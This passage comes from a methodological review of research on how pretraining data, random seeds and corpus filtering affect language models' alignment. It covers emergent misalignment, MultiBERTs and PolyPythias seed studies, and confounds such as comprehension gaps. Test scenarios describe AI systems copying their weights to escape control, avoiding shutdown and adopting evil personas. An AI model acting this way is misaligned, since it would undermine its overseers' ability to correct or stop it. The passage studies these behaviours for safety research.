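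*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) instead removes toxicity from a corpus before training. It reports a large drop in the trained models' toxicity and argues that this makes them easier to align later. The drop is consistent with Li and colleagues' base-model results, but the argument about later alignment doesn't obviously fit the rest of the table. To settle this, researchers would have to give models pretrained on the original and cleaned corpora the same post-training and measure how much each one changes.

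### Does pretraining decide which models become broadly misaligned?

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may start to recommend that AIs enslave people. If pretraining data made some models more prone to this, two equally well-behaved assistants could behave very differently after the same harmful fine-tuning.

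Tice and colleagues tested this on their four main assistants. They fine-tuned each one on three datasets of subtly harmful advice, about medicine, finance and extreme sports, and then asked it open questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used a language model to judge the answers and counted those that were coherent but clearly misaligned. All four assistants became misaligned, whichever dataset they were trained on. The rates varied, but no pretraining corpus was consistently better than the others. Even the aligned-text model, which had the lowest rate of misaligned choices beforehand, recommended "absolute censorship" after training on financial advice.

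The researchers may have changed the wrong text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the behaviour inside four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice about the same subjects. They compared the copies using sparse autoencoders, which break one model's activations into features, much as a crosscoder does for two models. Training on harmful advice strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those related to refusal and to being an assistant.

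Some of these features can cause the misbehaviour. Boosting one of them in the largest model made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. The feature normally activates on requests that the assistant adopt an "evil" persona.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents from Ai2's pretraining data for text that activates such features. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of ironic political commentary. Most of this isn't about AI, so a corpus with the AI text filtered out would still contain plenty of human villains. That might be why filtering didn't protect the model from emergent misalignment.

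The link to pretraining is still indirect. The four models had already been post-trained when the study began, so the features could have formed then. The documents also only stand in for the models' own pretraining data, which isn't public. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the documents, lightly reformatted, at most 4.6 percent of answers were misaligned, and about a third of the answers in that case were incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents raised the rate to about 11 percent, with few incoherent answers. Question-and-answer pairs based on random documents had a smaller effect, so the content mattered as well as the format. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may connect a character learned in pretraining to the role of assistant.

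In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining data, using an artificial language where every task has two acceptable answers. For example, a model given a sequence could name either the last item or the first. They labelled one answer aligned and the other misaligned, though neither is harmful. They pretrained four small models on corpora with between 32.5 and 100 percent misaligned answers, then trained them all to give the aligned ones. They then fine-tuned the models for eight steps on misaligned answers to one task in one context.

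When that task was the easiest one, 15 to 18 percent of the models' responses elsewhere were misaligned, whatever the corpus. When it was the hardest, the share rose from about 7 percent in the model pretrained on the fewest misaligned answers to about 15 percent in the model pretrained on the most. These figures include any misaligned answers the models already gave before the last step. But the same four models were used for both tasks, so those earlier answers can't easily explain why only the hard task shows a trend. Pretraining data can therefore influence how far the effects of bad fine-tuning spread, at least in a system this simple and for behaviour the model hasn't learned well.

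The closest positive evidence in natural language comes from O'Brien and colleagues, whose midtraining documents reliably limited the spread of misalignment in only one of three model sizes. There is little reason yet to think that ordinary variation in pretraining data determines which assistants become broadly misaligned, and the direct test used only one pretrained model per corpus.

### Testing a model more than once

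Two models can refuse equally often in an audit even though further training would change one model's refusal rate more easily than the other's. Testing behaviour once doesn't reveal this difference, which matters most when someone will train the model again, such as a developer partway through post-training or a customer who fine-tunes an open model.

An auditor can check for this by retraining the audited model and its reference model, but the result depends heavily on the training data. Tice and colleagues' assistants barely changed after training on harmless exercises but became broadly misaligned after bad advice. Refusal in the same OLMo model fell 32 points after training on UltraFeedback and 9 points after training on a smaller set of human votes. An auditor who tries one dataset and sees no change has therefore ruled out very little, and should at least include data like that of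 the model's next planned update.

Finding a hidden weakness without retraining would take less compute. *DANGERLENS* (2026) looks for internal differences between aligned models with different histories, then checks those differences by exposing the models to harmful examples. In the OLMo experiment, internal measurements didn't help much. Preference optimization changed the weights of the two main branches by almost exactly the same amount, and a probe for the internal direction associated with refusal didn't clearly separate the branches. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report what a model was trained on last, which would at least help auditors decide where to look.

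Retraining the audited model alone would show that its refusals are fragile, but not whether pretraining contributed to that fragility. If the researchers hadn't put the safety-text model through the same training, they could have mistaken the web-text model's 32-point drop for a normal effect of preference optimization.

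## How large a difference would chance alone produce?

If two models pretrained on different corpora behave differently after the same post-training, some or all of the difference could be due to chance. Even models trained on the same corpus with the same recipe differ, because training involves random choices. A program generates these choices from a number called a random seed. In pretraining, the seed mainly controls the initial weights and the order of the text.

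Suppose researchers train one model on each of two corpora, and one model flatters users more. The cause could be the corpus or chance variation in training. Asking the models more questions wouldn't show which, because it would only measure the difference between these two models more precisely. Tice and colleagues' comparison of models trained on different text about AI has this weakness, because it used one training run per corpus.

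The difference chance alone would produce depends on how much scores vary between runs on the same corpus, which can't be estimated from a single run per corpus. If the scores have a standard deviation of *s*, two single runs will differ by more than about 2.8 × *s* one time in twenty. A 29-point gap, like the one between the aligned-text and unfiltered assistants, is hard to explain by chance unless *s* is above 10 points. A 6-point gap could plausibly be due to chance if *s* were just over 2.

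### Twenty-five copies of BERT

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) measured this variation in BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. They pretrained 25 copies on the same books and Wikipedia articles, but gave each copy its own initial weights and text order. One run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips.

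They tested the copies for gender bias with Winogender, a set of 720 sentences about people in 60 occupations. They trained five small classifiers on top of each copy to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between the classifier's gender associations and the actual share of men and women in each job. A score of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means the associations follow the workforce perfectly.

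Accuracy hardly varied between copies, averaging 62.6 percent with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. The classifiers caused some of this variation, but not most of it. Averaged over five classifiers, the copies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with an expected 0.05 if pretraining made no difference. Sellam and colleagues then trained 25 classifiers for each of several copies. Although the copies were trained on identical text, one averaged 0.37 and another 0.57, a difference of 0.20 (p = 0.009).

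The researchers also tried to reduce the bias. After the original 2 million steps, they trained every copy for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. They then pretrained 25 new models from scratch on swapped text.

| Comparison | Average bias score | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original copies, then the same copies after extra training on swapped text (paired) | 0.423 → 0.261 | −0.162 | 0.001 |
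| Extra training on swapped text, then swapped text from the start (unpaired) | 0.256 → 0.192 | −0.064 | 0.132 |

(The average after extra training differs slightly between the rows because each comes from its own set of random resamples.)

The extra training clearly lowered the score, but by less than the 0.20 gap between those two untreated copies. Someone who trained only one model per corpus could easily have found no improvement, or one twice as large. Using the swapped text only briefly at the end of training produced about 70 percent of the reduction from using it throughout, which is further evidence that text can have a large effect when it comes last.

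Neither comparison completely isolates the effect of the pronouns. The original copies didn't get 50,000 extra steps on ordinary text, so the first difference includes any effect of longer training. The models trained from scratch filled in 20 hidden tokens per passage during pretraining, while the original copies filled in up to 80.

### Resampling the models as well as the questions

The p-values come from a method that Sellam and colleagues call the Multi-Bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if someone repeated the experiment, by drawing new samples from the data already collected. Researchers often resample only the test questions. The Multi-Bootstrap also resamples the pretrained models:

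1. Draw 25 models at random from the 25 available, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 occupations from the 60 available in the same way.
3. Calculate each drawn model's bias score on the drawn occupations and average over the models. If a model has several classifiers, average over those first.
4. Do the same for the treated models and subtract. In a paired comparison, use the treated versions of the models drawn in step 1. In an unpaired one, draw the treated models separately but keep the same occupations.
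5. Repeat all this 1,000 times. The spread of the differences shows the uncertainty, and the share that fall on the wrong side of zero is the p-value.

Pairing helps because a model's starting point affects its score both before and after treatment. Suppose three copies score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the same copies score 0.1, 0.25 and 0.45 after treatment (invented figures). The two groups overlap a great deal, but every copy improved by 0.10 or 0.15. Subtracting each copy's own earlier score removes most of the variation between copies. If both groups have standard deviation σ and the paired scores have correlation ρ, then

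Variance of the difference within a pair = 2σ² × (1 − ρ)

With no correlation, pairing gains nothing. With a correlation of 0.5, it halves the variance.

Resampling the models and the occupations separately shows which contributes more uncertainty to a result. In the unpaired comparison, Sellam and colleagues got a p-value of 0.005 when they resampled only the models and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations. More of the uncertainty therefore came from the small number of occupations (60) than from the small number of models (25 per group), so adding occupations to the test would have helped more than pretraining more models.

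The bootstrap can't make up for having too few models. With one model per corpus, step 1 draws the same model every time, so the calculation treats the variation between runs as zero. With only a handful of models, it still tends to understate the uncertainty. A narrow confidence interval calculated from thousands of test questions also leaves out the variation between runs when it is used to compare corpora.

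### How many models does a comparison need?

A standard formula gives a rough answer for unpaired models. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect δ at the usual 5 percent significance level,

Models per corpus ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

The value of σ for the bias score is uncertain. The range from 0.1 to 0.7 suggests about 0.15, since 25 draws from a bell curve typically span about four standard deviations. The reported σ, after averaging over five classifiers, is 0.11. The table gives estimates for both values.

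| Standard deviation between seeds | Models per corpus to detect an effect of 0.162 | Models per corpus to detect half that effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 8 | 29 |
| 0.15 | 14 | 54 |

These estimates assume that both groups vary equally and that the test adds no error. The number of pairs needed is the number of unpaired models needed per corpus multiplied by (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation within pairs. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 14 models per corpus to 7 pairs.

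Training fourteen models on each of two corpora takes 28 pretraining runs. At the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues spent, those runs would cost nearly a million dollars. With models the size of the smallest Olmicro model, they would take about 28 days on one machine with eight GPUs. Proper replication is therefore practical with small models, but researchers then have to argue that the result carries over to large ones.

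### Seeds in models that generate text

BERT is small and doesn't generate text the way an assistant does. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of seeds in models that do generate text this way. It added nine training runs to the existing one at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A new seed changed the initial weights, the order of the documents, and which documents shared a training passage.

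Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable from seed to seed, but models with different seeds often chose different answers to the same question. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was only about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On four-option questions, a κ of 0.5 means choosing the same answer about 62 percent of the time, if the models use all four options equally often. These models are weak and probably guess on many questions, so stronger models may agree more.

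Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters went wrong, with sudden jumps in training loss (the error in predicting text) and sharp drops in accuracy. If the true failure rate is one in five, a researcher who trains one model on each of two corpora has about a one-in-three chance of comparing a normal model with an abnormal one. These failures are visible in the training records, so a researcher can exclude such runs, provided that the rule for excluding them is fixed in advance and applies to both corpora.

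Gender-bias scores varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects small, unreliable tests more than real differences in bias. That is plausible, but all the models answered the same questions, so the different scores do reflect different answers. The models might not differ in the same way on another test of gender bias.

Larger models may vary less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five PolyPythias seeds at each size by the probabilities they gave to possible next tokens. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two models with probabilities p and q is

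Divergence = Σ p × log(p / q)

summed over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the models agree exactly.

The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they grew apart, because they were starting to use context and each did so differently. Every model kept getting better at predicting text throughout both phases. The models then slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster, and the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

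Convergence was also uneven across words. The models' predictions became similar for common words and for function words such as "the", but stayed further apart for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the start. This calls for caution about dispositions, because whether an adviser calls a plan "brilliant" or "risky" depends on content words. Fehlauer and colleagues only tested models of up to 410 million parameters, so we don't know how far the trend continues in larger ones.

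### Would using the same seed remove the noise?

Giving a model and its pretraining variant the same seed seems unlikely to cancel out chance if the models are trained from scratch. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the loss of models with 300 million parameters varied over five runs. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed and 0.0072 when only the order changed.

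If the two sources added up, changing both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Either one alone seems to be enough to produce nearly all the variation. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so these figures alone are weak evidence, but other experiments have given similar results. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that when fine-tuning BERT, the initial weights of the final layer and the data order each produced about the same amount of variation, only slightly less than the two combined.

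Three runs of the 160-million-parameter model are mislabeled in the PolyPythias release as differing from the original only in their initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared the earliest checkpoints and found that these runs share both the initial weights and the data order of the original, so they are imperfect repeats of the same run. Yet by the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of runs with a different data order.

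The error also affects research that relied on the labels. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these runs to separate the effects of data order and initial weights, and suggested that the influence of different kinds of training text is somewhat more sensitive to data order. The runs can't support that comparison if they all started from the same weights.

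Even exact repeats of a training run can give different results. Nadkarni and colleagues found this in their OLMo 2 experiments, and they attribute the variation to splitting the work across many GPUs. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the selected multiple-choice questions had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4.9 points over three reruns, after just 150 steps. The model had only just learned those questions, so its answers may have been unusually easy to change. Most of the effects of editing the text were several times larger than this noise. The smallest effect, a drop of 3.8 points in the 1-billion-parameter model, was only about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the edited runs, which was 2.8 points.

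Engineers can prevent this kind of noise. Kim and colleagues set up their training so that a rerun matches the original bit for bit. But this doesn't make the run typical of runs on the same corpus. If someone edits the training text, the new run can diverge from the original for reasons that have little to do with the content of the edit.

It is therefore safest to treat variants trained from scratch as unpaired, even if they share a seed. Variants branched from a shared checkpoint late in pretraining are better suited to pairing because, as in the BERT experiment, each pair starts from weights that already contain most of what the two models will have in common. Researchers still need several starting checkpoints from separate runs, because repeating a branch from one checkpoint shows only how the text affects that model.

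### From stable test scores to dispositions

Stable benchmark scores are poor evidence that a disposition is stable. Pretraining trains a model to predict text, and models that predict it equally well can still differ in behaviour that has little effect on their predictions. In the BERT experiment, accuracy on Winogender was almost constant while the bias score on the same sentences varied widely.

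Sellam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned the copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary questions, two models fine-tuned from the same copy agreed 93.6 percent of the time, and two from different copies agreed 90.1 percent of the time. On questions designed to defeat a common shortcut, agreement fell to 88.3 percent for models from the same copy and 81.9 percent for models from different copies. Accuracy on those questions varied by almost 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) likewise found that initial weights and data order affected how models handled unfamiliar kinds of input, to about the same degree, but didn't affect accuracy on familiar kinds.

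An average over many tests can also hide variation in one of them. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models on artificial sequences before ordinary text, with three seeds. Averaged over a broad set of tasks, the benefit was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and the scores of models trained without the artificial sequences varied by 1.6 points. With only one seed, the researchers could have reported either a small harm or a small benefit.

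Few studies have directly measured how much dispositions vary by chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that earlier studies of pretraining seeds in generative models included no model trained to refuse harmful requests. No one seems to have published a measurement of flattery or shutdown avoidance across several pretraining seeds followed by identical post-training. Li and colleagues trained two models on each mixture of ordinary and 4chan text, which is too few to estimate the spread reliably.

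Repeating only the post-training takes much less compute, so there is more evidence about how results vary between post-training runs. However, any chance effects of pretraining are the same in all of these runs. Itzhak and colleagues found that cognitive-bias scores varied somewhat more between fine-tuning seeds than MMLU scores did. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), models trained on politically unbalanced text exaggerated the imbalance with all three post-training seeds.

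Suitable models for the missing experiment are hard to find. Anyone could post-train the PolyPythias models and test them for flattery, but even the largest would make a very weak assistant. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with different seeds, which would be far more useful, but the developers haven't released those models.

### What replicates have in common

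Seed replicates can also help to explain a disposition that an auditor has already found. Write the score of the *i*th model trained on corpus P as

Score = μ(P) + e*ᵢ*

where μ(P) is the average over all possible seeds and e*ᵢ* is the accident of that run. If one model flatters users 40 percent of the time and nine replicates do so about 10 percent of the time, most of the flattery is an accident. The developer could simply use another run, and rewriting the corpus would probably be a waste of effort. If all ten flatter users 40 percent of the time, the cause lies in something they share, which could be the corpus, the architecture or the training recipe.

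To find what replicates have in common, the auditor has to look at the scores themselves, because subtracting one replicate's score from another's cancels μ(P) and leaves only e₁ − e₂. The two BERT copies with bias scores of 0.37 and 0.57 differ by 0.20, but they share a larger association between gender and occupation. A diffing tool applied to two replicates would miss this shared association, just as comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model misses what fine-tuning left unchanged. Measuring how much of μ(P) is due to the text requires models trained on a different corpus, with enough runs on each corpus to average out chance differences.

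A corpus might also change how often training goes wrong without much affecting a typical run. Suppose three of ten models trained on one corpus try to avoid shutdown, and none of ten trained on another do. Even if the corpus had no effect, chance alone would put all three in the same group about a fifth of the time. Tracing a rare disposition to the text would therefore take many more runs than tracing a steady shift in an average score.

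## What else changes when the corpus changes?

Even if researchers train enough models on each corpus to average out chance, any remaining difference between the models may not come from the text they meant to change. Editing hundreds of billions of tokens may also repeat some documents, produce a less capable model, or leave the model unable to understand the test. Each of these side effects is a potential confound, an unintended difference between the models that could explain a result attributed to the intended one.

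### What a filter takes out and what fills the gap

The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used to filter out text about AI also removed many harmless documents. Because the list paired "robot" with "goals" as well as with negative words, it would remove a report on a robot football match. One flagged document is a podcast transcript that consists mostly of an advertisement for a course on professional networking, followed by a guest's remark that people would be in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species. The flagged text dealt mainly with science, software, biology, and military or government affairs, so the filtered model trained on less text about these subjects as well as about AI.

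Losing such text could skew a result in either direction. A model trained on fewer reports about weapons might choose gentler actions for reasons unrelated to AI, and one trained on less text about software might misread a question about a server. To check for this, researchers could train another variant that keeps the text about AI but loses an equal amount of other text on the same topics. If that model changes just as much, removing the text about AI didn't cause the difference.

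Replacing the flagged 9.3 percent with randomly chosen retained documents left about 453.5 billion distinct tokens in a corpus of 500 billion, so about one retained document in ten should appear at least twice, and one in 200 at least three times. This much repetition probably matters little. But if a filter removed half of a corpus, each remaining document would appear twice on average, which could strengthen whatever the model learns from it. A sham filter controls for this by removing the same share of documents at random and filling the gap in the same way.

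Adding documents can also change the order of the other documents. Tice and colleagues reshuffled the data for the models that trained on synthetic documents throughout, and suspect the new order caused some of the variation in those models' abilities. Like a new random seed, a new order can raise or lower a result. Researchers can mostly avoid this by replacing each document in place with one of the same length, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with OLMo 2's text.

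A reused baseline is easier to overlook. Tice and colleagues took the unfiltered model's pretraining from an earlier project and ran only the later stages. This model had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first, both before and after post-training. Late branches from the same pretraining checkpoint showed a weaker tendency, so the earlier project can't be the whole reason. Still, the comparison can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of anything else that differed between the projects. Pretraining the baseline again alongside the other models would remove this doubt, but it would require another full run.

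### Differences in ability

Models learn more from some text than from other text, so a pretraining variant may be more or less capable overall. After post-training, the unfiltered model in that study averaged 49 percent on seven tests of ability, and the filtered model averaged 48 percent. The model with aligned text added throughout averaged 45 percent, and the model with misaligned text added throughout averaged 46 percent.

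The gap is larger than those averages on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. The unfiltered model scored 66 percent, while the two models with synthetic text scored 55 and 54 percent, not far above guessing. If that weakness had made them guess on the misalignment questions, their rates on the matched questions would be near 50 percent, not 12 and 27. Weaker ability therefore can't explain their low rates, and may even have made the drop look smaller.

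Differences in ability matter more when misbehaviour takes skill. A model that can't plan several steps ahead won't carry out a blackmail scheme, whatever its disposition, so the weaker of two models may look safer. Researchers can give both models harmless tasks of the same length and difficulty and check that they do about equally well. If they don't, an earlier checkpoint of the stronger model may match the weaker one's ability, but the two will then have had different amounts of training.

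### A close match between two small corpora

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, also learns its vocabulary from text. If each corpus has its own tokeniser, the two models receive the same question as different token sequences, and corpora with equal word counts yield different numbers of training tokens.

In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) measured the second effect. They trained small models on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and on BabyLM 2026, a mixture of speech to children, dialogue, simple Wikipedia articles and other text. They matched the corpora at 10 million and 37 million words and used the same architectures and training recipes. Each corpus had its own tokeniser with 16,000 entries.

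The BabyLM text had 1.37 times as many tokens as the *Britannica* text for the same number of words, so the BabyLM models trained for more steps. Based on the token counts at 10 million words, about 44 percent of the excess consisted of markers between documents, because the average BabyLM document has fewer than nine words and the average *Britannica* article has over 1,000. To test whether the extra steps mattered, Vaira and colleagues retrained four of the BabyLM models and stopped each after as many steps as its *Britannica* counterpart.

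The table shows two of the four models, both with 58 million parameters. The distilled model learned from the predictions of two larger models as well as from the text. In the grammar test, a model has to pick the acceptable sentence from a pair, and in the entity tracking test it has to identify which objects are in which boxes after a series of moves.

| Accuracy at 10 million words (%) | Britannica | BabyLM | BabyLM, equal steps |
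|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, distilled | 64.7 | 71.8 | 70.2 |
| Grammar, not distilled | 63.0 | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| Entity tracking, distilled | 37.1 | 14.8 | 16.4 |
| Entity tracking, not distilled | 26.1 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| World knowledge, distilled | 49.8 | 50.1 | 51.0 |

The extra steps explain only about 1.5 points of the distilled model's 7-point advantage in grammar. BabyLM models also scored higher in all 20 grammar comparisons across two seeds, so this result seems reliable. *Britannica* models scored higher in 18 of 20 comparisons on entity tracking, but the size of their lead is much less certain. One distilled model led by 23 points with one seed and 5 with the other, and the undistilled model above lost its lead once the number of steps was equal.

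Some entity-tracking prompts were longer than the 128-token sequences the models had trained on, so the test software cut off the beginning. When two models have separate tokenisers, the cut can fall in different places. Vaira and colleagues repeated the test with a 256-token limit, and the *Britannica* models still scored higher in every matched pair they rechecked.

The world-knowledge scores are all close to 50 percent, which is what guessing would give. Two models that score at chance both fail the test, but they may have nothing else in common. Models this small can show that a corpus affects skills, but they are too weak for questions about shutdown or deception. The corpora also differ in formality, topic and document length, so, as Vaira and colleagues point out, comparing two corpora can't show which property produced the different skills.

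Sharing one tokeniser between the corpora removes the difference in vocabulary but can leave the filtered model with tokens it almost never trains on. For example, a tokeniser trained on unfiltered text may have a token for "OpenAI", which might rarely appear in the filtered corpus. The filtered model's internal representation of that token could then stay close to its random starting values, and a question containing the word might produce an erratic answer. Researchers can check their test questions for rarely trained tokens and reword the questions that contain them.

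### Familiar formats and familiar questions

A model also does better on a test that looks like its training text. If a filter also removes many quizzes, the model trained on the filtered data may handle multiple-choice questions poorly and answer closer to chance. Tice and colleagues reduced this risk by giving all four main models multiple-choice practice in both midtraining and post-training. Asking the same question in several formats also helps, since a disposition should show up in free conversation as well as in multiple-choice answers.

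When the training text overlaps with the test, it pushes the model toward the answer it recommends, so a narrow lesson can look like a broad disposition. In that study, the overlap was deliberate for the questions with matching documents. But the comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models may also involve some overlap, because the questions are based on published writing about AI safety. The unfiltered corpus may have included some of that writing, while the blocklist would have removed most of it from the filtered corpus.

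Researchers can search both corpora for a test's sources and drop the questions that overlap. They can also have someone else write new questions in another style. The most demanding control is to use a different kind of test, such as the chat and agentic evaluations on which OpenAI found little consistent difference between models trained on aligned and misaligned text.

### Does the model understand the question?

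In one of the misalignment questions, the model has found a security flaw that would let it copy its own weights to an outside server. It can either exploit the flaw or report it to its developers. To understand what is at stake, a model must have learned that it consists of its weights and that developers can't correct or switch off a copy they don't control. A model that has read nothing about AI might still choose to report the flaw, because ordinary writing about computer security describes reporting flaws as responsible. That choice wouldn't be evidence about its disposition toward shutdown.

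A model that doesn't understand a question may guess, which moves its score toward 50 percent. It may instead rely on a superficial cue, such as which option sounds more polite or conventional, and this can move the score in either direction.

The filtered base model of Tice and colleagues shows signs of ignorance on some tests. It scored higher than the unfiltered model on dark personality traits, and its answers about the "Big Five" traits stayed closer to chance. The researchers think it had a poor understanding of how an "AI system" should behave. But filtering lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 31 percent. More guessing can't explain that drop, because it would have moved the rate toward 50 percent, but greater reliance on cues could. If ignorance explains the filtered model's worse result on dark traits, it might also explain its better result on misalignment.

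To allow for cues as well as guessing, suppose a model understands a share *c* of the questions and chooses the misaligned action on a share *d* of those. On the rest, it chooses the misaligned action at a rate *g* that depends on guessing or cues. Then

Score = c × d + (1 − c) × g

Two hypothetical models each choose the misaligned action on 10 percent of the questions they understand. The first understands 90 percent of the questions and the second 40 percent. If both guess at random between two options on the rest, they choose the misaligned action on 14 and 34 percent of all questions. If both instead always pick the kinder-sounding option on the rest, and that option is the aligned one, the rates are 9 and 4 percent. The less knowledgeable model looks much worse in the first case and slightly better in the second, although both models have the same disposition on the questions they understand.

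A comprehension check estimates *c* separately. The instruction that Tice and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, to answer as a misaligned AI would, makes a suitable one. Giving it to the filtered and unfiltered models would show whether the questions are as clear to them as they were to GPT-5.2. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't understand, and its success rate on this task is *r*, then

c = 2r − 1

A model that picks the misaligned option 70 percent of the time when told to would understand about 40 percent of the questions. Researchers could also ask factual questions about each scenario, such as which action the developers would find out about or what would happen to the assistant afterwards. They should ask these in a separate conversation so that the check doesn't give the model hints for the main test. The fairest comparison uses only the questions both models understand.

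Neither outcome of such a check is conclusive. A small model may fail because it can't follow the instruction, even if it has the concept. It may also pass without the concept by relying on words such as "secretly" in the misaligned option. Rewriting the options so that such words appear equally often in both would make this kind of pass less likely.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the finished assistants understood the questions. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four on harmful advice, the assistants chose misaligned answers to these questions substantially more often. A model that couldn't tell the options apart would have had trouble shifting toward one of them. But a rise that stopped near 50 percent could also mean that the fine-tuning had confused the models. All four had also been through post-training by then, which may have taught the filtered model some of what it had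 missed.

### Putting the text back

Restoring the information the filter removed is a stronger test. The easiest way is to add to the prompt a short, neutral explanation of what weights are and how developers correct or shut down a model. Both models should get it, because a longer prompt might also change the unfiltered model's answers. If the gap between their answers closes, missing knowledge probably caused it.

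A prompt may not be enough to teach an unfamiliar concept, so researchers could also take a late checkpoint of the filtered model and continue training it on the removed documents. This restores facts about AI together with stories of AIs behaving badly, so it can confirm that the removed text mattered but not show why. Training two branches from the checkpoint would be more informative. One would train on factual text that explains shutdown, oversight and deception without describing how any AI reacts to them, and the other on the same amount of ordinary text. If the filtered model's rate of misaligned choices rose from 31 percent toward 45 percent only in the branch with factual text, ignorance of these concepts would explain much of the original gap. If the rate rose only after researchers added the stories, that would support the view that models imitate the AIs they read about.

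Tice and colleagues came close to this experiment with one model, which they trained on the filtered corpus plus aligned synthetic documents. Those documents restored detailed descriptions of AIs in high-stakes situations. The table compares misaligned choices on the matched questions. The last column is the unfiltered model's odds of a misaligned choice divided by the filtered model's.

| Misaligned choices (%) | Unfiltered | Filtered | Ratio of odds |
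|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no synthetic text | 44.7 | 30.9 | 1.8 |
| Base model, aligned text added | 9.2 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| After post-training, no synthetic text | 41.0 | 31.4 | 1.5 |
| After post-training, aligned text added | 12.4 | 10.6 | 1.2 |

These results don't settle whether the filtered model mainly lacked knowledge. Filtering did make much less difference, in percentage points, once both models had been trained on the synthetic documents, as we would expect if it had. But two low rates can't differ by many percentage points, and on the odds scale the effect of filtering didn't shrink at all in the base models, though it did after post-training. The documents also contain good examples as well as information, and each figure comes from one training run.

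Why a model behaves well matters, because good behaviour that depends on missing information may end when a user supplies that information or a later training run includes it. For example, a model won't try to copy its weights if it has never encountered the idea, but it might after a user explains it. A developer relying on such a gap should test for it directly, then check what the model does once it has the information. For some topics, the gap is the aim. Tice and colleagues suggest that removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning may be worthwhile, because such text could help the model infer when it is being watched.

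### A model trained on text from before 1931

Several of these confounds occur together in talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), who describe the model in *Introducing talkie*, also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. They hope such models will show how far the behaviour and dispositions of language models depend on the web, which nearly all other models have learned from directly or indirectly.

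The twin is more capable than talkie. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the twin's lead on tests of knowledge, but talkie still did worse on average. The two were similar on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect the remaining gap comes from the mix of subjects in the old text and from errors in scanning it.

Scanning errors alone can make a large difference. In separate experiments, the researchers trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. Models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. If talkie gives a confused or abrupt answer, the cause may be damaged text rather than the attitudes of the 1920s. Researchers could control for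 this by adding similar errors to the twin's web text. To separate the effect of the text's age from that of its genre, they could also train a twin on modern books, newspapers, patents and case law.

Some later knowledge leaked into talkie's corpus. Old works can carry modern introductions or footnotes, and some modern documents have the wrong date. The researchers filtered the corpus for anachronisms, but talkie still knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaks make the two models more alike, so comparing them should usually understate the effect of the corpus.

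The leaks don't seem to have made later text familiar in general. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures prediction error in bits per byte, which allows comparison between models with different tokenisers. The error of talkie's base model rose from 1.14 on text from before its cutoff to 1.61 on later text, an increase of 41 percent. Llama 3.1 8B's error rose by 42 percent across its own cutoff in 2023.

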